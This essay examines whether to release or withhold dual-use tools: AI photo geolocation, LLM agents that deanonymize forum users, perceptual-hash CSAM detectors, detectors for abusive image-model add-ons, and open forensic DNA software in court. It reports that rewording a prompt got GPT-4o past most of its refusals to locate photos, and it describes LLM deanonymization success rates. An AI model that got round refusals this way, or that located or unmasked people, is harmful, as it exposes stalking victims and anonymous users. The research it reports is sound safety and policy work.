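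Models' ability to locate photos also varies by region. *Where on Earth?* (Qian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on 810 images. On the street-level part of the test, models scored 42.7% higher on images from YouTube videos, mostly of Europe and the Americas, than on images from the Chinese site Bilibili. Because the public alternatives are weaker in China, a specialized tool trained on Chinese streets could add more risk there than a similar tool would in Europe. A developer needs to test with photos from the places where the tool would be used.

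### What withholding a specialized model still prevents

Withholding the weights of a tool that locates images only to the city level now prevents very little misuse. Anyone can already download GeoVista, a specialized model whose developers published its weights, code and test set. The Decoder's *GeoVista brings open source AI geolocation to near parity with top commercial* notes that their paper does not address misuse. Developers can also build on general models. The method in *GeoMetric* (2026), which is based on an open model with 8 billion parameters, ranked first in 15 of 20 comparisons with rivals including PIGEON.

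Finding the right house is still much harder than finding the right city. In *Perceive to Hypothesize, Verify to Ground* (2026), GeoVista placed 39.2% of one set of test photos within 25 km of their true location but only 1.6% within 500 meters. 404 Media reports that Graylark's tool can sometimes find the house, even from an indoor photo with no window in view. Heinen, who sells the tool, told Silverman that using a language model for geolocation is "like using a chainsaw to do surgery versus a scalpel." None of these studies tested Graylark's tool, so the size of its advantage is unknown. But if it can find addresses that free tools can't, publishing it would add a serious risk even though many people can already find the city.

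Much of that precision probably comes from the reference data. When Haas and colleagues added the step that compares a scene with stored pictures, PIGEON's share of guesses within 1 km rose from 1.3% to 4.8%, while its country-level accuracy barely changed. Raven's search of property listings seems to work similarly. For tools like these, withholding the reference pictures may matter more than withholding the model.

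Hosted models also refuse some requests, which a downloaded model without safeguards would not. In the tests by Luo and colleagues, GPT-4o gave a usable answer for only 13% of the photos. These refusals are weak protection, because with a different prompt the model answered for 74% of the photos it had passed over, and it placed 11.6% of the passed-over photos within 564 meters of the correct location. Abstaining can also hide a model's ability. In *GeoGuesser Bench*, GPT-5.2 often gave no answer, but when it did answer on one set, it averaged 4,324 points, more than GPT-5.4, which answered every time. Still, a host can tighten its refusals, and in 2025 people who avoided hosted models had to use weaker ones. The best downloadable model that Qian and colleagues tested scored 34.7% overall, against 56.3% for the best hosted one.

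Victims have few ways to defend themselves once a good tool is public. Luo and colleagues tried five protections and found none that worked reliably without spoiling the picture or blocking harmless requests. Llama Guard 4, a filter for unsafe content, consistently rated the photos as safe. Blurring the telling details left others that the models could use. The misleading edits that Shi and colleagues devised worked much better, and with Gemini they cost about 6 cents and took about 36 seconds per photo. But a woman in hiding can't apply them to pictures she posted years ago, or to those her friends post.

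### Linking pseudonymous accounts

Detectives and abusers may both want to know who is behind an anonymous account. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) measured how well language models can identify such people. They chose users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had publicly linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles, so that they could check the models' answers without exposing anyone. They then removed the links, names and other direct identifiers. An AI agent with web access correctly identified 226 of 338 people and named the wrong person for 25, at $1 to $4 per attempt.

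A second experiment included the kind of baseline that most studies of photo geolocation lack. Lermen and colleagues built a system to match 987 LinkedIn profiles with their owners' accounts among about 89,000 on Hacker News. When set so that 99% of its answers were right, the system found the correct account for 45.1% of the profiles. An older statistical method, adapted from an attack on anonymous film ratings, did so for 0.1%. This difference overstates what the system adds for someone who is after one person, because a skilled investigator would notice the same clues. Lermen and colleagues say that models mainly lower the cost. The lower cost matters most to someone with thousands of targets, such as a government looking for dissidents.

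They published their results but withheld the agent, its exact prompts and tool settings, the matching code and the processed data. They argued that publishing the results added little risk, because anyone moderately skilled could already do the same with public models, and that users and platforms can't respond to a danger they don't know about. Releasing the code, however, would in their view make the attack trivial to attempt on people who really are anonymous.

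These two positions are consistent if the code mainly helps people who could not write it themselves. Lermen and colleagues didn't test this, but they describe the matching system in enough detail for a good programmer to build something similar, much as readers could rebuild Kierston. Withholding the code probably stops a jealous former partner who can't program. It will stop fewer people as AI models get better at writing software, but the public loses little because the paper still contains the warning.

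A month later, by contrast, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) published the code for their study, *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*. In the hardest version of the film-ratings problem, their agents identified 79.2% of people, compared with 56.0% for an older method. Part of the study is a controlled benchmark called InferLink, and code for running a benchmark is probably less useful to an attacker than a system built to search real accounts.

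### From test scores to harm

A score on a test like these doesn't measure a stalker's chance of success, partly because that chance depends on the number of candidates. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (2026) reports that an attack on chatbot users' anonymity identified 50–75% of users in a group of about 30, but at most 10% in groups of 500 to 1,500. The system that Lermen and colleagues built was less affected by group size. With 90% of its answers right, it found 68.3% of matches among 1,000 accounts and 55.2% among 89,000.

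Many searches also have no right answer, because the person has no account on the site. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for the share of a tool's answers that are correct:

precision = (π × TPR) ÷ (π × TPR + π × FMR + (1 − π) × FPIR)

Here π is the share of people searched for who have an account on the site. TPR is the share of those people whom the tool matches correctly, and FMR is the share whom it matches with the wrong account. FPIR is the share of people without an account whom the tool matches with one anyway. If everyone searched for had an account, a hypothetical tool with a TPR of 50% and both error rates at 2% would be right in 96% of its answers. If only one in a hundred had an account, 20% of its answers (0.005 ÷ 0.025) would be right, and the rest would point to strangers. A more cautious setting reduces these errors but finds fewer people. Lermen and colleagues estimated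 that their approach could keep 90% of its answers right even if only one person in 10,000 had an account, but it would then find about 9% of those who did.

Nobody can ethically run a trial on real victims, so researchers use substitutes, each with its own bias. People who link their forum account to LinkedIn probably reveal more about themselves than people who are hiding, so Lermen and colleagues may overstate how many anonymous users the method would identify. *AgentDoxx* (2026) uses 822 invented interviews based on public information about real people. This avoids exposing people who chose to stay anonymous, but an invented interview may contain more or fewer clues than a real one. The photo studies probably understate the risk, because both Luo and colleagues and Shi and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows only what is in the picture. A former husband may already know which town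 his wife moved to. A tool that can only identify the town would then add nothing, but one that can tell two streets apart could give him the information he still needs to find her.

Reports of misuse don't fill this gap, because most cases probably never come to light. A woman whose stalker appears at her door may never learn how he found her, and if he ran a downloaded model on his own computer, no company has a log of the search. Shi and colleagues cite a US Justice Department estimate that 2.7 million people were stalked with the help of technology in 2019, but they don't say how many of those cases involved a photo. The lack of known cases is therefore weak evidence that a published tool is harmless. It is somewhat stronger evidence when the tool is hosted and the host has checked for misuse.

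Any estimate will also go out of date. Haas and colleagues withheld a model in 2023, and by 2026 downloadable models could match it at the scale of a city. A tool that is the only one able to find addresses today may have free alternatives in a year or two. A developer who withholds a tool because of its marginal risk should repeat the comparison when major new models appear, since there may no longer be much reason to keep it closed.

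## Whether keeping a detector secret stops offenders from evading it

Software that recognizes child sexual abuse material is of little use to a stalker, so the main risk in releasing such a detector is that offenders will learn to evade it. Developers can try to prevent this by keeping the detector secret, but some of its parts are much easier to keep secret than others.

### How matching works

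Websites and police find known abuse images mainly by comparing perceptual hashes. A website computes a hash of each upload and measures how far it is from those on a list of hashes of known images. If the distance is below a set match threshold, the site treats the upload as a probable copy.

If each fingerprint is a row of 256 zeros and ones and the threshold is 30 differences, a resized copy whose fingerprint differs from a listed one in 12 places would match, and an unrelated photo that differs in 120 would not. A higher threshold catches more altered copies but also flags more innocent pictures. If one innocent upload in a million matched, a site with 100 million uploads a day would have to review about 100 false matches daily.

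The algorithm, the list and the threshold can each be open or secret. An offender who has the algorithm can test his edits, and if he also has the list, he can check which of his files the police already know.

UK police add the abuse material they find to the national Child Abuse Image Database, which holds millions of files. According to the UK government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a border officer can scan a phone for these files in about 15 seconds. The scan misses images not yet in the database, so an offender with newly made or generated pictures doesn't need to evade it.

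### PhotoDNA and PDQ

Microsoft developed its hashing algorithm, PhotoDNA, with Dartmouth College. In 2009 it began sharing the program with organizations that ran it on their own machines, according to Microsoft's *Organizations, Businesses & Non-Profits*, but it did not publish the algorithm. It now also offers a free cloud service to companies that host users' content. Microsoft's *PhotoDNA FAQ* says that an outside firm vets each applicant and that customers must let Microsoft audit their use, so that the service is used only against child abuse. Police can license the program directly, but most get it inside forensic products. *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA* gives Griffeye as an example.

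The FAQ gives no reason for keeping the algorithm itself secret, though fear of evasion was presumably one. In Microsoft's *How PhotoDNA for Video is being used to fight online child exploitation* (2018), Courtney Gregoire of its Digital Crimes Unit said the company wanted to put PhotoDNA "in as many hands as possible", and more than 200 organizations were already using it. Wide distribution conflicts with secrecy, because every copy on a customer's machine gives more people a chance to leak the program.

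Facebook, now Meta, by contrast, published its photo-matching algorithm, PDQ, in 2019, together with one for video. Davis and Rosen, in *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer*, gave two main reasons. Small companies and non-profits could find abusive content without developing their own software, and organizations could exchange hashes more easily. Organizations need a shared algorithm to exchange hashes, because a PDQ hash can't be compared with a PhotoDNA hash. A small forum without a PhotoDNA license therefore can't use a list of PhotoDNA hashes, even if the list's owner is willing to share it.

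Facebook published the algorithms but not its lists of hashes. For example, it shared its hashes of terrorist propaganda with partner companies through an industry group. Davis and Rosen say little about evasion, although they mention work with four US universities on detecting deliberate changes to photos and videos.

PhotoDNA has leaked, and outsiders have reverse-engineered it. *White-Box Attacks on PhotoDNA Perceptual Hash Function* (Deryck, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, 2026) showed serious weaknesses in PhotoDNA.

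Secrecy probably made evasion harder for some years, during which PhotoDNA helped identify millions of images. It also kept most independent experts from examining the design while hundreds of organizations came to depend on PhotoDNA. If Microsoft had published the algorithm in 2009, researchers might have found the problems while PhotoDNA was still easy to replace, or offenders might have found them first. PDQ's history doesn't settle the question, because there seem to be no public figures on how often offenders evade either system.

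### Why a detector needs some secrets

Cryptographers generally follow Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 rule that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Many people have to know the design, so it will probably get out, and replacing it is slow, while a key can be changed in seconds. To replace a hashing algorithm such as PhotoDNA, the owner of a list of image fingerprints has to recompute each one from the original illegal images, and every website that uses the list has to switch.

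But a detector has no real equivalent of a key. Someone who tries a nearly correct key on a good cipher learns nothing, whereas someone who can run a perceptual hash learns something from each attempt, because the hash has to give similar pictures similar fingerprints. The hash list is secret and easy to update, like a key, but an offender can often guess that a picture is on it, especially if the picture has circulated for years.

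A more realistic aim is a detector that stays hard to evade after its design becomes public. *Evaluation without Generation* (Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at MIT, Boston University and the child-safety organization Thorn, argues for signals that an offender can't change without changing what the file does. By the same reasoning, an edit that defeats an image detector should also spoil the image. A developer can also combine detectors that work differently, so an offender has to defeat all of them. Facebook, for example, has used several techniques to hash terrorist propaganda.

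An offender also takes a risk each time he tests a file on a detector that runs only on a website's servers. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026) explains that US law requires platforms to report abuse material when they become aware of it. In the UK, new rules from the regulator Ofcom would require sites to permanently ban adults they catch sharing such material, from February 2027 if Parliament approves. *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules* (Martin, 2026) reports that Ofcom says it has no power to require scanning on people's own devices, which would put at least part of the detector on offenders' own phones.

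The same rules will make more people responsible for running detectors. They extend hash matching to more sites, including pornography services, according to *Ofcom tightens rules on child sexual abuse imagery*, from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds abuse images online and works to get them removed. Large platforms will also have to look for abuse images that nobody has fingerprinted, though only in content that users share publicly. If every site runs its own copy of a detector, a leak becomes more likely. Using a few central services could reduce that risk, but an undiscovered flaw in one of them would affect every site that relies on it.

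### Detectors for image models specialized in abuse

Offenders make new abuse images by adapting image models whose weights are public. Many use a LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a small add-on file that changes what a large model draws. The IWF found a web page with links to models that could imitate 128 named victims. Websites that host add-ons need to screen them, but generating a sample picture to test a suspicious one could itself be a crime. They can't rely on the uploader's description either. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (Africa, Heine and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, examined 63,288 add-ons on one site and found detailed training records for only about 21%.

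Suriyakumar and colleagues screen an add-on without producing a picture. They attach it to its base model, feed in random noise, and record activity in some of the model's internal layers over 30 processing steps. They then average the recordings into a signature:

signature(Δ) = [H(Δ, ν₁) + H(Δ, ν₂) + … + H(Δ, νₘ)] ÷ m

Here Δ is the add-on, each ν is a different noise sample, m is the number of samples, and H is the average internal response over the 30 steps. A simple classifier uses the signature to sort add-ons by whether they were trained on ordinary pictures, adult pornography or abuse material.

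The researchers first tested the method on lawful stand-ins, training 1,000 add-ons on ordinary pictures and 1,000 on adult pornography. The classifier separated the two groups almost perfectly, though the researchers regard this as the best performance possible under controlled conditions. They then tested about 1,000 add-ons from a public site, before and after changing the files in a way that did not affect the images they produced. A detector's score is the chance that it ranks a random pornographic add-on above a random ordinary one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The new method scored 0.924 before the change and 0.943 after it. A simpler detector that reads the raw weights fell from 0.920 to 0.832, because it had partly relied on superficial differences in how people train the two kinds of add-on.

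Suriyakumar and colleagues also arranged a test of their method on 126 add-ons specialized in abuse. The add-ons stayed with organizations authorized to hold them. The method identified all 126. It wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of ordinary add-ons for two of the three base models and 4.2% for the third.

This is strong early evidence, but the samples are small. The test had only 18 abusive add-ons for one base model, and a detector that misses 15% of such add-ons would still catch all 18 about one time in twenty. The people who made the files presumably didn't know about the detector, so the test doesn't show how well it would work once they did. A site that screened 100,000 harmless add-ons a month would also wrongly flag 1,000 at a 1% error rate and 4,200 at 4.2%, and its staff couldn't settle the doubtful cases by generating pictures.

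Africa and colleagues read the weights directly and don't need to run the model at all. They start from a simplified description of the change that an add-on makes to one layer of the model:

ΔW = γ w aᵀ

In this formula, a is the cue that activates the change, w is what the add-on contributes to the picture, and γ is the strength of the change. The detector extracts the direction of w, which stays the same if someone alters only the cue or the strength.

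The researchers trained the detector entirely on harmless add-ons, using the apparent age of computer-generated faces as a stand-in for abuse. It distinguished between add-ons trained on children, youths and adults with an average score of 0.993. When they applied it to 627 add-ons trained on unrelated subjects, such as birds and landscapes, it did not confidently assign any to an age group. They also built add-ons that hid what they had been trained on. The average score then fell to 0.83, although it was still 0.96 for children.

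These results show that an add-on's subject can be read from its weights, but not that the detector can recognize abuse. It would probably also flag an add-on that a parent had trained on family photos. Africa and colleagues acknowledge that success on harmless stand-ins doesn't guarantee success on models that combine children with sexual content. The test that Suriyakumar and colleagues arranged on real abusive add-ons is more informative, even though it was small.

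Both teams published their methods in detail but withheld anything that would help readers find the abusive or suspicious add-ons. Suriyakumar and colleagues also said they would delete their pornographic data sets and the add-ons trained on them. Africa and colleagues described several alterations that their detector withstood but withheld two evasion methods that worked moderately well. Publishing those two methods would have been irresponsible, but without them readers learn almost nothing about how the detector fails. A site considering the detector should first ask for the unpublished results.

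Researchers could rebuild either method from the papers, but they could not lawfully collect abusive add-ons to train or test it on. Some offenders already have such add-ons. Withholding the files therefore protects the victims they depict, but it hinders researchers who want to test the methods more than it hinders those offenders.

### How to report a flaw

In computer security, a researcher who finds a flaw usually tells the maker in private and publishes after the maker has fixed it, a practice called coordinated disclosure. Suriyakumar and colleagues ask researchers to follow it by sending them a description of the flaw, a working demonstration and any plans to publish, then waiting to publish until every current user has the fix.

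That arrangement suits a detector whose users are known and want it to work. The arrangement would be much harder to manage if anyone could download the trained detector, because the developers couldn't tell when everyone had updated.

Mai and colleagues argue that coordinated disclosure works poorly for most other flaws in this field. Established centers take reports of software flaws and pass them to the companies affected, but no equivalent exists for the misuse of image generators. A researcher who finds a weakness shared by several companies' detectors has to work out whom to tell, and the recipients may have no lawful way to check the report.

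The other difficulty is that many of the people who could fix a problem don't want to. The owner of a service that makes nude pictures of real people without their consent profits from what the researcher wants to stop, so a warning gives the owner time to get around the new detector. Some owners may only be careless. Mai and colleagues cite a test of 155 face-swapping services in which 70% complied with requests for nude images. Some of those might have added a filter if asked, but a researcher can't easily tell in advance which ones.

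It makes sense to treat a flaw differently depending on whether offenders already exploit it. Mai and colleagues think that describing a common trick does little harm, while inventing a new one may give offenders an ability they lacked. A new trick could spread quickly because, according to the UK government, offenders' forums offer advice on avoiding detection. Before submitting their paper, Mai and colleagues showed a draft to policy and law enforcement specialists, who advised them on what was sensitive. This is a reasonable substitute for a coordinating body, but only for researchers who have such contacts.

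### Legal limits on testing

A hashing algorithm applies the same calculation to every picture, so anyone who has it can lawfully look for flaws using holiday photos. Developers can't fully test a detector meant to recognize abuse, or models specialized in abuse, without real abuse images. They also can't safely check whether an image model's safeguards work. Hanson (2025), a UK minister, wrote in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* that the law either blocked companies from testing whether AI could produce abuse images or exposed them to serious legal risk.

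Parliament responded with section 111 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026, which became law in April. It allows ministers to create a legal defense for people they authorize to carry out such tests. Those authorized could include AI developers and charities such as the IWF, according to the UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*. The defense was still not in operation in November 2026, Mai and colleagues report. The United States has no comparable federal or state exemption.

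The same Act creates an offense of making, possessing or supplying a generator of child abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) includes a defense for people who acted to prevent, detect or investigate crime, though this part of the Act was not in force in August. A researcher would have to prove that defense after being charged, a risk few universities are likely to take, so authorization in advance would be far more useful.

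Until the UK defense is available, developers have to rely on stand-ins, which Mai and colleagues warn may mislead them. A model may represent abuse differently from adult pornography or ordinary pictures of children, and offenders may train their add-ons in ways that researchers haven't imitated. Mai and colleagues suggest that once the defense is working, authorized organizations repeat the tests on real material to learn which stand-ins can be trusted. For now, the law keeps honest testers from finding some weaknesses that offenders can find.

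### Which secrets last

A secret is more likely to last if few people know it, and a leak does less damage if what leaked can be changed quickly. Many people had access to PhotoDNA's algorithm, and it was hard to change quickly. The table shows how the other parts of a detector compare on these two points.

| Secret | What the holder can do after a leak | How long secrecy is likely to help |
|---|---|---|
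| Hashing algorithm | Recompute the whole list with a new algorithm and get every site to switch | Delays evasion, possibly for years |
| Hash list | Add new entries, but not hide the old ones again | Can last if a few organizations hold the list and others query it over a network |
| Match threshold | Change it the same day, at the cost of more misses or more false alarms | Can last, but adds little once offenders have the algorithm |
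| Weights of a trained detector | Retrain it, which may not remove the weakness | Can last while the detector runs only on its host's servers |
| Unfixed flaw | Repair the detector as fast as possible | Delays evasion until someone else finds the flaw |

The developer of a new hashing algorithm should expect it to become public and should invite outsiders to attack it before anyone depends on it. Publishing an old algorithm is harder to justify if it has known weaknesses and is still widely used, because publication would help offenders who never found the leaked copy. Its owner should have a replacement ready before publishing it. Until then, the old detector is still worth running because it can catch people who take no precautions. In trials at the UK border, over 80% of the people asked let officers examine their devices. Of the 44 devices examined, 70% produced useful intelligence, about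 a third of it relevant to child protection.

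## What openness gives investigators, courts and defendants

A developer also needs an estimate of the good a release would do, and this too depends on the alternative. If vetted agencies would get the tool anyway, open release helps solve more cases mainly through the agencies that vetting or price would have kept out. A rough yearly estimate for those agencies is:

extra cases advanced = A × C × (p₁ − p₀)

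Here A is the number of agencies that would use the tool only if it were open, and C is the number of suitable cases each handles in a year. The share of those cases that move forward is p₁ with the tool and p₀ without it. If 300 such agencies each handle ten suitable cases a year, and the tool raises the share that move forward from 40% to 45%, open release would move 150 more cases forward each year.

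The developer should count wrong leads separately, because each one may send police to an innocent person. It should also count identified victims separately. PhotoDNA has helped identify millions of images, but many are copies of the same picture, so that total is a poor measure of how many children have been found. The developer should subtract the time people spend checking the tool's output from the analyst hours the tool saves.

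A developer that can't supply every agency at once could measure p₁ and p₀ by choosing the first recipients by lottery and comparing both groups' cases over the same months. The hardest number to estimate is probably A. About three quarters of US police agencies have fewer than 25 officers, and so very few computer specialists, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement*. Most of them could use free code only if someone else ran it for them or packaged it as a finished program, as happens with some free tools for European police.

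### How much investigators have gained so far

The largest claims about saved time come from vendors. Truleo and Axon say their report-drafting software cuts the time police officers spend on reports by 80–90%. In one survey, 62% of officers spent more than two hours a day on reports, so a cut of that size would save them at least 1.6 hours a day. But the most rigorous study to date found no saving, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

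Officers also have to catch the software's mistakes. In experiments at Carnegie Mellon University, experienced officers edited reports that contained invented details, omissions and events in the wrong order. They missed many of the errors, including a false statement that a suspect was holding a knife. They had no training in editing AI-generated text and knew they were taking part in research, so trained officers might do better on real cases.

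DNA software offers clearer examples of results that investigators could not otherwise have had. In one Pennsylvania case, the state police laboratory could not tell whether a mixture of several people's DNA on a gun included Hunter Anderson's. A private company, Cybergenetics, analyzed the laboratory's data with its program TrueAllele and found very strong evidence that it did. *United States of America v. Hunter Ryan Anderson* (Bove, 2026), an opinion of the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit, describes the case.

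Even when only software can produce a DNA result, prosecutors may not need it to win the case. Police had found the gun in the bedroom where Anderson was, in a bag with his ID, so prosecutors might have convicted him without the DNA. A vendor that counts every match as a case solved will overstate the software's benefit.

### Tools that search public sources

Many newer investigator tools do open-source intelligence, which is research using public or commercially available information, such as social media posts. The term doesn't refer to whether the tool's code is open. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) reviews 74 studies, 37 of them directly about using AI for this work or for related investigations.

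Only one study measured how often a complete system invented information, and it found a rate of 4% under favorable conditions that nobody else can reproduce. If 4% of the statements in a 50-statement report were invented, a detective would have to check all 50 to find the two false ones.

None of the systems tracked the origin of its findings well enough for a court. An investigator who relies on a social media post needs a saved copy of it, a record of who collected it and when, and a link from each conclusion to the evidence behind it. Posts can change or disappear, but Palmieri and colleagues found no study that preserved copies of its sources. They also found that none of the more advanced systems, which choose their own searches or retrieve documents before answering, was designed to produce admissible evidence. Fourteen studies were mainly about collecting information, and four were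 about human review of the results.

The review also has weaknesses. It covers studies chosen by expert judgment rather than through a repeatable search, and the system it describes as the most complete proof of concept for an AI agent is Palmieri's own. Most of the studies date from 2023 to 2025, so current models are probably more accurate than those reviewed, but a better model doesn't create missing records. If a tool's code is open, one competent police laboratory could add proper record-keeping and share it with others, whereas users of a closed tool have to wait for the vendor to add it.

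Open weights can also help investigators keep a case confidential, because they can run the model on their own machines. When police use a hosted model, another company can see whom they are looking for. In one test in the review, models sorted Twitter posts by whether they concerned computer security. GPT-4 scored 0.94 out of 1, and GPT4All, which is free and open, scored 0.90, so a unit could do this screening itself with little loss of accuracy. Harder work may need a specialized model. In the same test, the chatbots were about 25% worse than such models at extracting details such as internet addresses and the names of malicious programs.

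### Why DNA software became the test case

Openness also lets outsiders find errors before those errors help convict someone. Lawyers have argued about this most thoroughly over probabilistic genotyping, the kind of DNA analysis that TrueAllele performs. This statistical software works quite differently from a language model, but the U.S. Department of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence and Criminal Justice* (2024) defines AI broadly and notes that most AI in criminal justice is still conventional statistics.

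The programs report a likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = P(the DNA data, if the suspect contributed) ÷ P(the DNA data, if an unrelated person contributed instead)

TrueAllele calculated a ratio of 11.5 trillion for Anderson. The ratio compares two explanations of the DNA and is not the odds that he was guilty. To calculate it, the program has to account for fragments of a person's DNA that fail to appear and stray fragments from contamination. Programmers choose how to model these effects, and nobody can check the result by hand.

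New York City's medical examiner developed a program of this kind, the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST), which was used in thousands of prosecutions. The office fought to keep the source code secret, but a federal judge refused to block a subpoena for it. Nathaniel Adams, a systems engineer who works as a defense expert, then found that the program omitted some DNA locations from its calculation without notifying the user. One line of code removed data whenever a set of frequencies totaled more than 0.97. The published papers on FST did not mention this. The news organization ProPublica later obtained an order releasing the code, and the medical examiner's office said it would phase the program out. This account comes from the New Jersey Appellate Division's opinion in *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021).

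FST had been through several validation studies, in which scientists run a program on samples and check its answers. Such tests reveal a hidden condition only if some of the samples trigger it, but someone who reads the code can see it directly. Even if a program gives the right answer for 1,000 samples, a fault could still affect up to about 0.3% of similar samples, at the usual 95% confidence level, and possibly a larger share of any kind that wasn't tested.

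Errors in STRmix, a rival program from New Zealand and Australia, are weaker evidence for the value of reading code. One error affected 60 criminal cases in Queensland and went unnoticed for nearly three years. Two computer scientists, Mats Heimdahl and Jeanna Matthews, told the New Jersey court that nobody had found STRmix's errors until independent experts examined the code. But the Appellate Division acknowledged that testing had found them first. STRmix (2021), the program's developer, complained that several briefs in the case had misdescribed its software. Testing can therefore find serious faults, although FST shows that code review can find some that validation misses.

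### Pickett and Arteaga

Prosecutors had charged Corey Pickett over a fatal shooting in Jersey City. TrueAllele linked him to DNA on a revolver and a ski mask, including samples the laboratory could not interpret by traditional methods. It did not link his co-defendant to any of the samples. Pickett asked for the source code so that Adams could test whether the program worked as Cybergenetics said, but the trial judge refused.

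The Appellate Division reversed that decision in February 2021. It held that defendants who show a particular need may examine the code and development records of a new genotyping program under a protective order, which limits who may see the material and what they may do with it. The judge must consider whether the request has a rational basis, how specific it is, how to protect the company's secrets, and any other relevant facts. Cybergenetics lists a protective order issued in Pickett's case on March 1, 2021.

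Prosecutors had offered 36 validation studies as evidence that TrueAllele was reliable. Seven had appeared in peer-reviewed journals, but Mark Perlin, a co-founder of Cybergenetics, was an author of six and had advised on the seventh. Upturn, a group that works on technology and justice, added that the version used in Pickett's case was newer than any in the studies. An update can introduce faults that tests of earlier versions could not have caught.

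In *State v. Arteaga* (2023), the same court applied similar reasoning to face recognition. New York police had run a search that returned Francisco Arteaga as a possible match for a robber on surveillance footage, and witnesses then picked him out of a set of photographs. The court ordered disclosure of information about the software and the search, although police had used the match only as a lead. If the search was unreliable, police may have shown the witnesses an innocent man who happened to look like the robber.

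A defendant identified by face recognition needs more than open code and weights. The software ranks people from a gallery, so an expert running the same model on a different gallery would get different candidates. The defense also needs the photo police submitted, any edits they made to it, the full list of candidates and the match threshold. A vendor can and should save these records for every search, even if it keeps its model closed.

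### The vendors' reply

Vendors answer that testing is a better check than reading code. Cybergenetics says that researchers have completed more than forty validation studies of TrueAllele without needing the source code. The program has about 170,000 lines, and Perlin estimated that one person would take eight and a half years to read them all. In Forensic Magazine's *How Courts Decide When Computer DNA Evidence is Reliable*, he asks why anyone would do that instead of testing the software.

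Heimdahl and Matthews instead see the program's size as a reason to expect flaws. The Markup's *Powerful DNA Software Used in Hundreds of Criminal Cases Faces New Scrutiny* (2021) quotes their estimate of six flaws per 1,000 lines of code, which would mean about 1,000 in TrueAllele. The estimate is an industry average, not a count of TrueAllele's flaws, and many flaws of this kind might never change a likelihood ratio. An expert also doesn't need to read every line, and could start with the sections that calculate the ratio or decide which data to discard.

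The vendors also argue that disclosure would expose trade secrets. Perlin told the New Jersey court that at least ten other groups had developed similar software and that competitors would value the code. This is a legitimate commercial concern, but it has little to do with public safety, because reading the code would hardly help an offender avoid leaving DNA. Secrecy is easier to justify for detectors that offenders could learn to evade, though even there it can leave serious flaws undiscovered.

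In March 2026 the Third Circuit largely accepted the argument for testing. It upheld the use of TrueAllele against Anderson and ruled that his lawyers did not need the source code. They had already received the algorithm, a log of changes to the code, and the chance to use a computer running TrueAllele with about 27,000 other DNA profiles. Bove wrote that the question was whether the defense could run tests that might prove the program wrong. That standard works fairly well for faults that ordinary samples would trigger, but less well for rare ones like FST's.

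The two courts applied different legal tests. In *Pickett*, New Jersey required general acceptance in the relevant scientific fields, and the judges treated computer science as one of them. The Third Circuit treated acceptance as one of several signs of reliability and looked for it only among specialists in forensic DNA. It was also satisfied with a false-positive rate of 0.005% from a study that Perlin himself conducted with Virginia's forensic laboratory.

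Cybergenetics' *Appellate Decisions* (2026) counts more than fifty rulings that admitted TrueAllele after a challenge. Higher courts reviewed and upheld nine of them. The rulings are not all independent, since the Appellate Division pointed out that many courts had relied on a 2012 Pennsylvania decision, which rested on two studies that Perlin had co-written. In 2026 New Jersey's Supreme Court ordered a full hearing on fingerprint evidence because a century of judges accepting it had not settled whether it was reliable, according to Criminal Legal News' *New Jersey Supreme Court Orders Plenary Hearing Before Special Adjudicator*.

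In August 2025, federal rule-makers published a draft Rule 707 for comment. It would apply the reliability test for expert testimony to machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert. The draft would not by itself give defendants a right to see source code.

### What open alternatives add

Anyone can obtain several other genotyping programs and their source code. They are useful even when a case rests on a closed program, because either side can run the same DNA data through them. Cybergenetics did so for Anderson with five such programs, and Forensic Magazine reports the results.

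| Program | Likelihood ratio for Anderson |
|---|---|
| likeLTD 5.5 | 1,710 |
| Lab Retriever | 2,300 |
| LRmix | 111 million |
| likeLTD 6.3 | 2.56 trillion |
| EuroForMix | 17.2 trillion |
| TrueAllele | 11.5 trillion |

All six programs connected Anderson to the gun, so it is unlikely that a bug in TrueAllele alone produced the match. Bove called the results similar, but the highest is about ten billion times the lowest. Perlin explains the difference by saying that the two programs with results in the trillions are the most powerful. More advanced models can extract more information from the same data.

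The spread could matter in a case with less other evidence. If a program's ratios are accurate, an unrelated person will get a ratio of 1,710 or more at most once in 1,710 comparisons. In a search through a million unrelated people, up to about 585 could score that high by chance, but almost certainly none would reach 11.5 trillion. A jury that saw only TrueAllele's figure would not know how much it depended on the choice of program.

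### Inspection under a protective order

Letting a defense expert inspect a tool is a compromise between secrecy and publication, but what the expert can learn depends on the terms of the inspection. Some vendors have refused to allow even this. The Champion, a magazine for criminal defense lawyers, reported in 2018 that vendors of forensic software often prohibit independent review.

Cybergenetics first offered to let Pickett's expert inspect the code under supervision and on video, at a time and place the company chose. He could take handwritten notes but had to hand them over afterward, and he would automatically owe $1 million if he breached the terms. The company later dropped the demand for his notes but kept most of the other terms. Adams objected that he could not run the code or email specialists in biology and statistics. Pickett's lawyers proposed a less restrictive order that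 would still have barred developers of competing software.

| | Cybergenetics' terms | Defense's proposed terms | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools for the review | Pen and paper | Analysis software, notes and screenshots | Any |
| Help from other experts | No email | Anyone who accepts the order | Anyone |
| Use of the findings | This case only | This case only, with filings under seal | Any case, or published research |
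| Protection of trade secrets | Close supervision and a $1 million penalty | Civil and criminal penalties | Little beyond copyright and patents |

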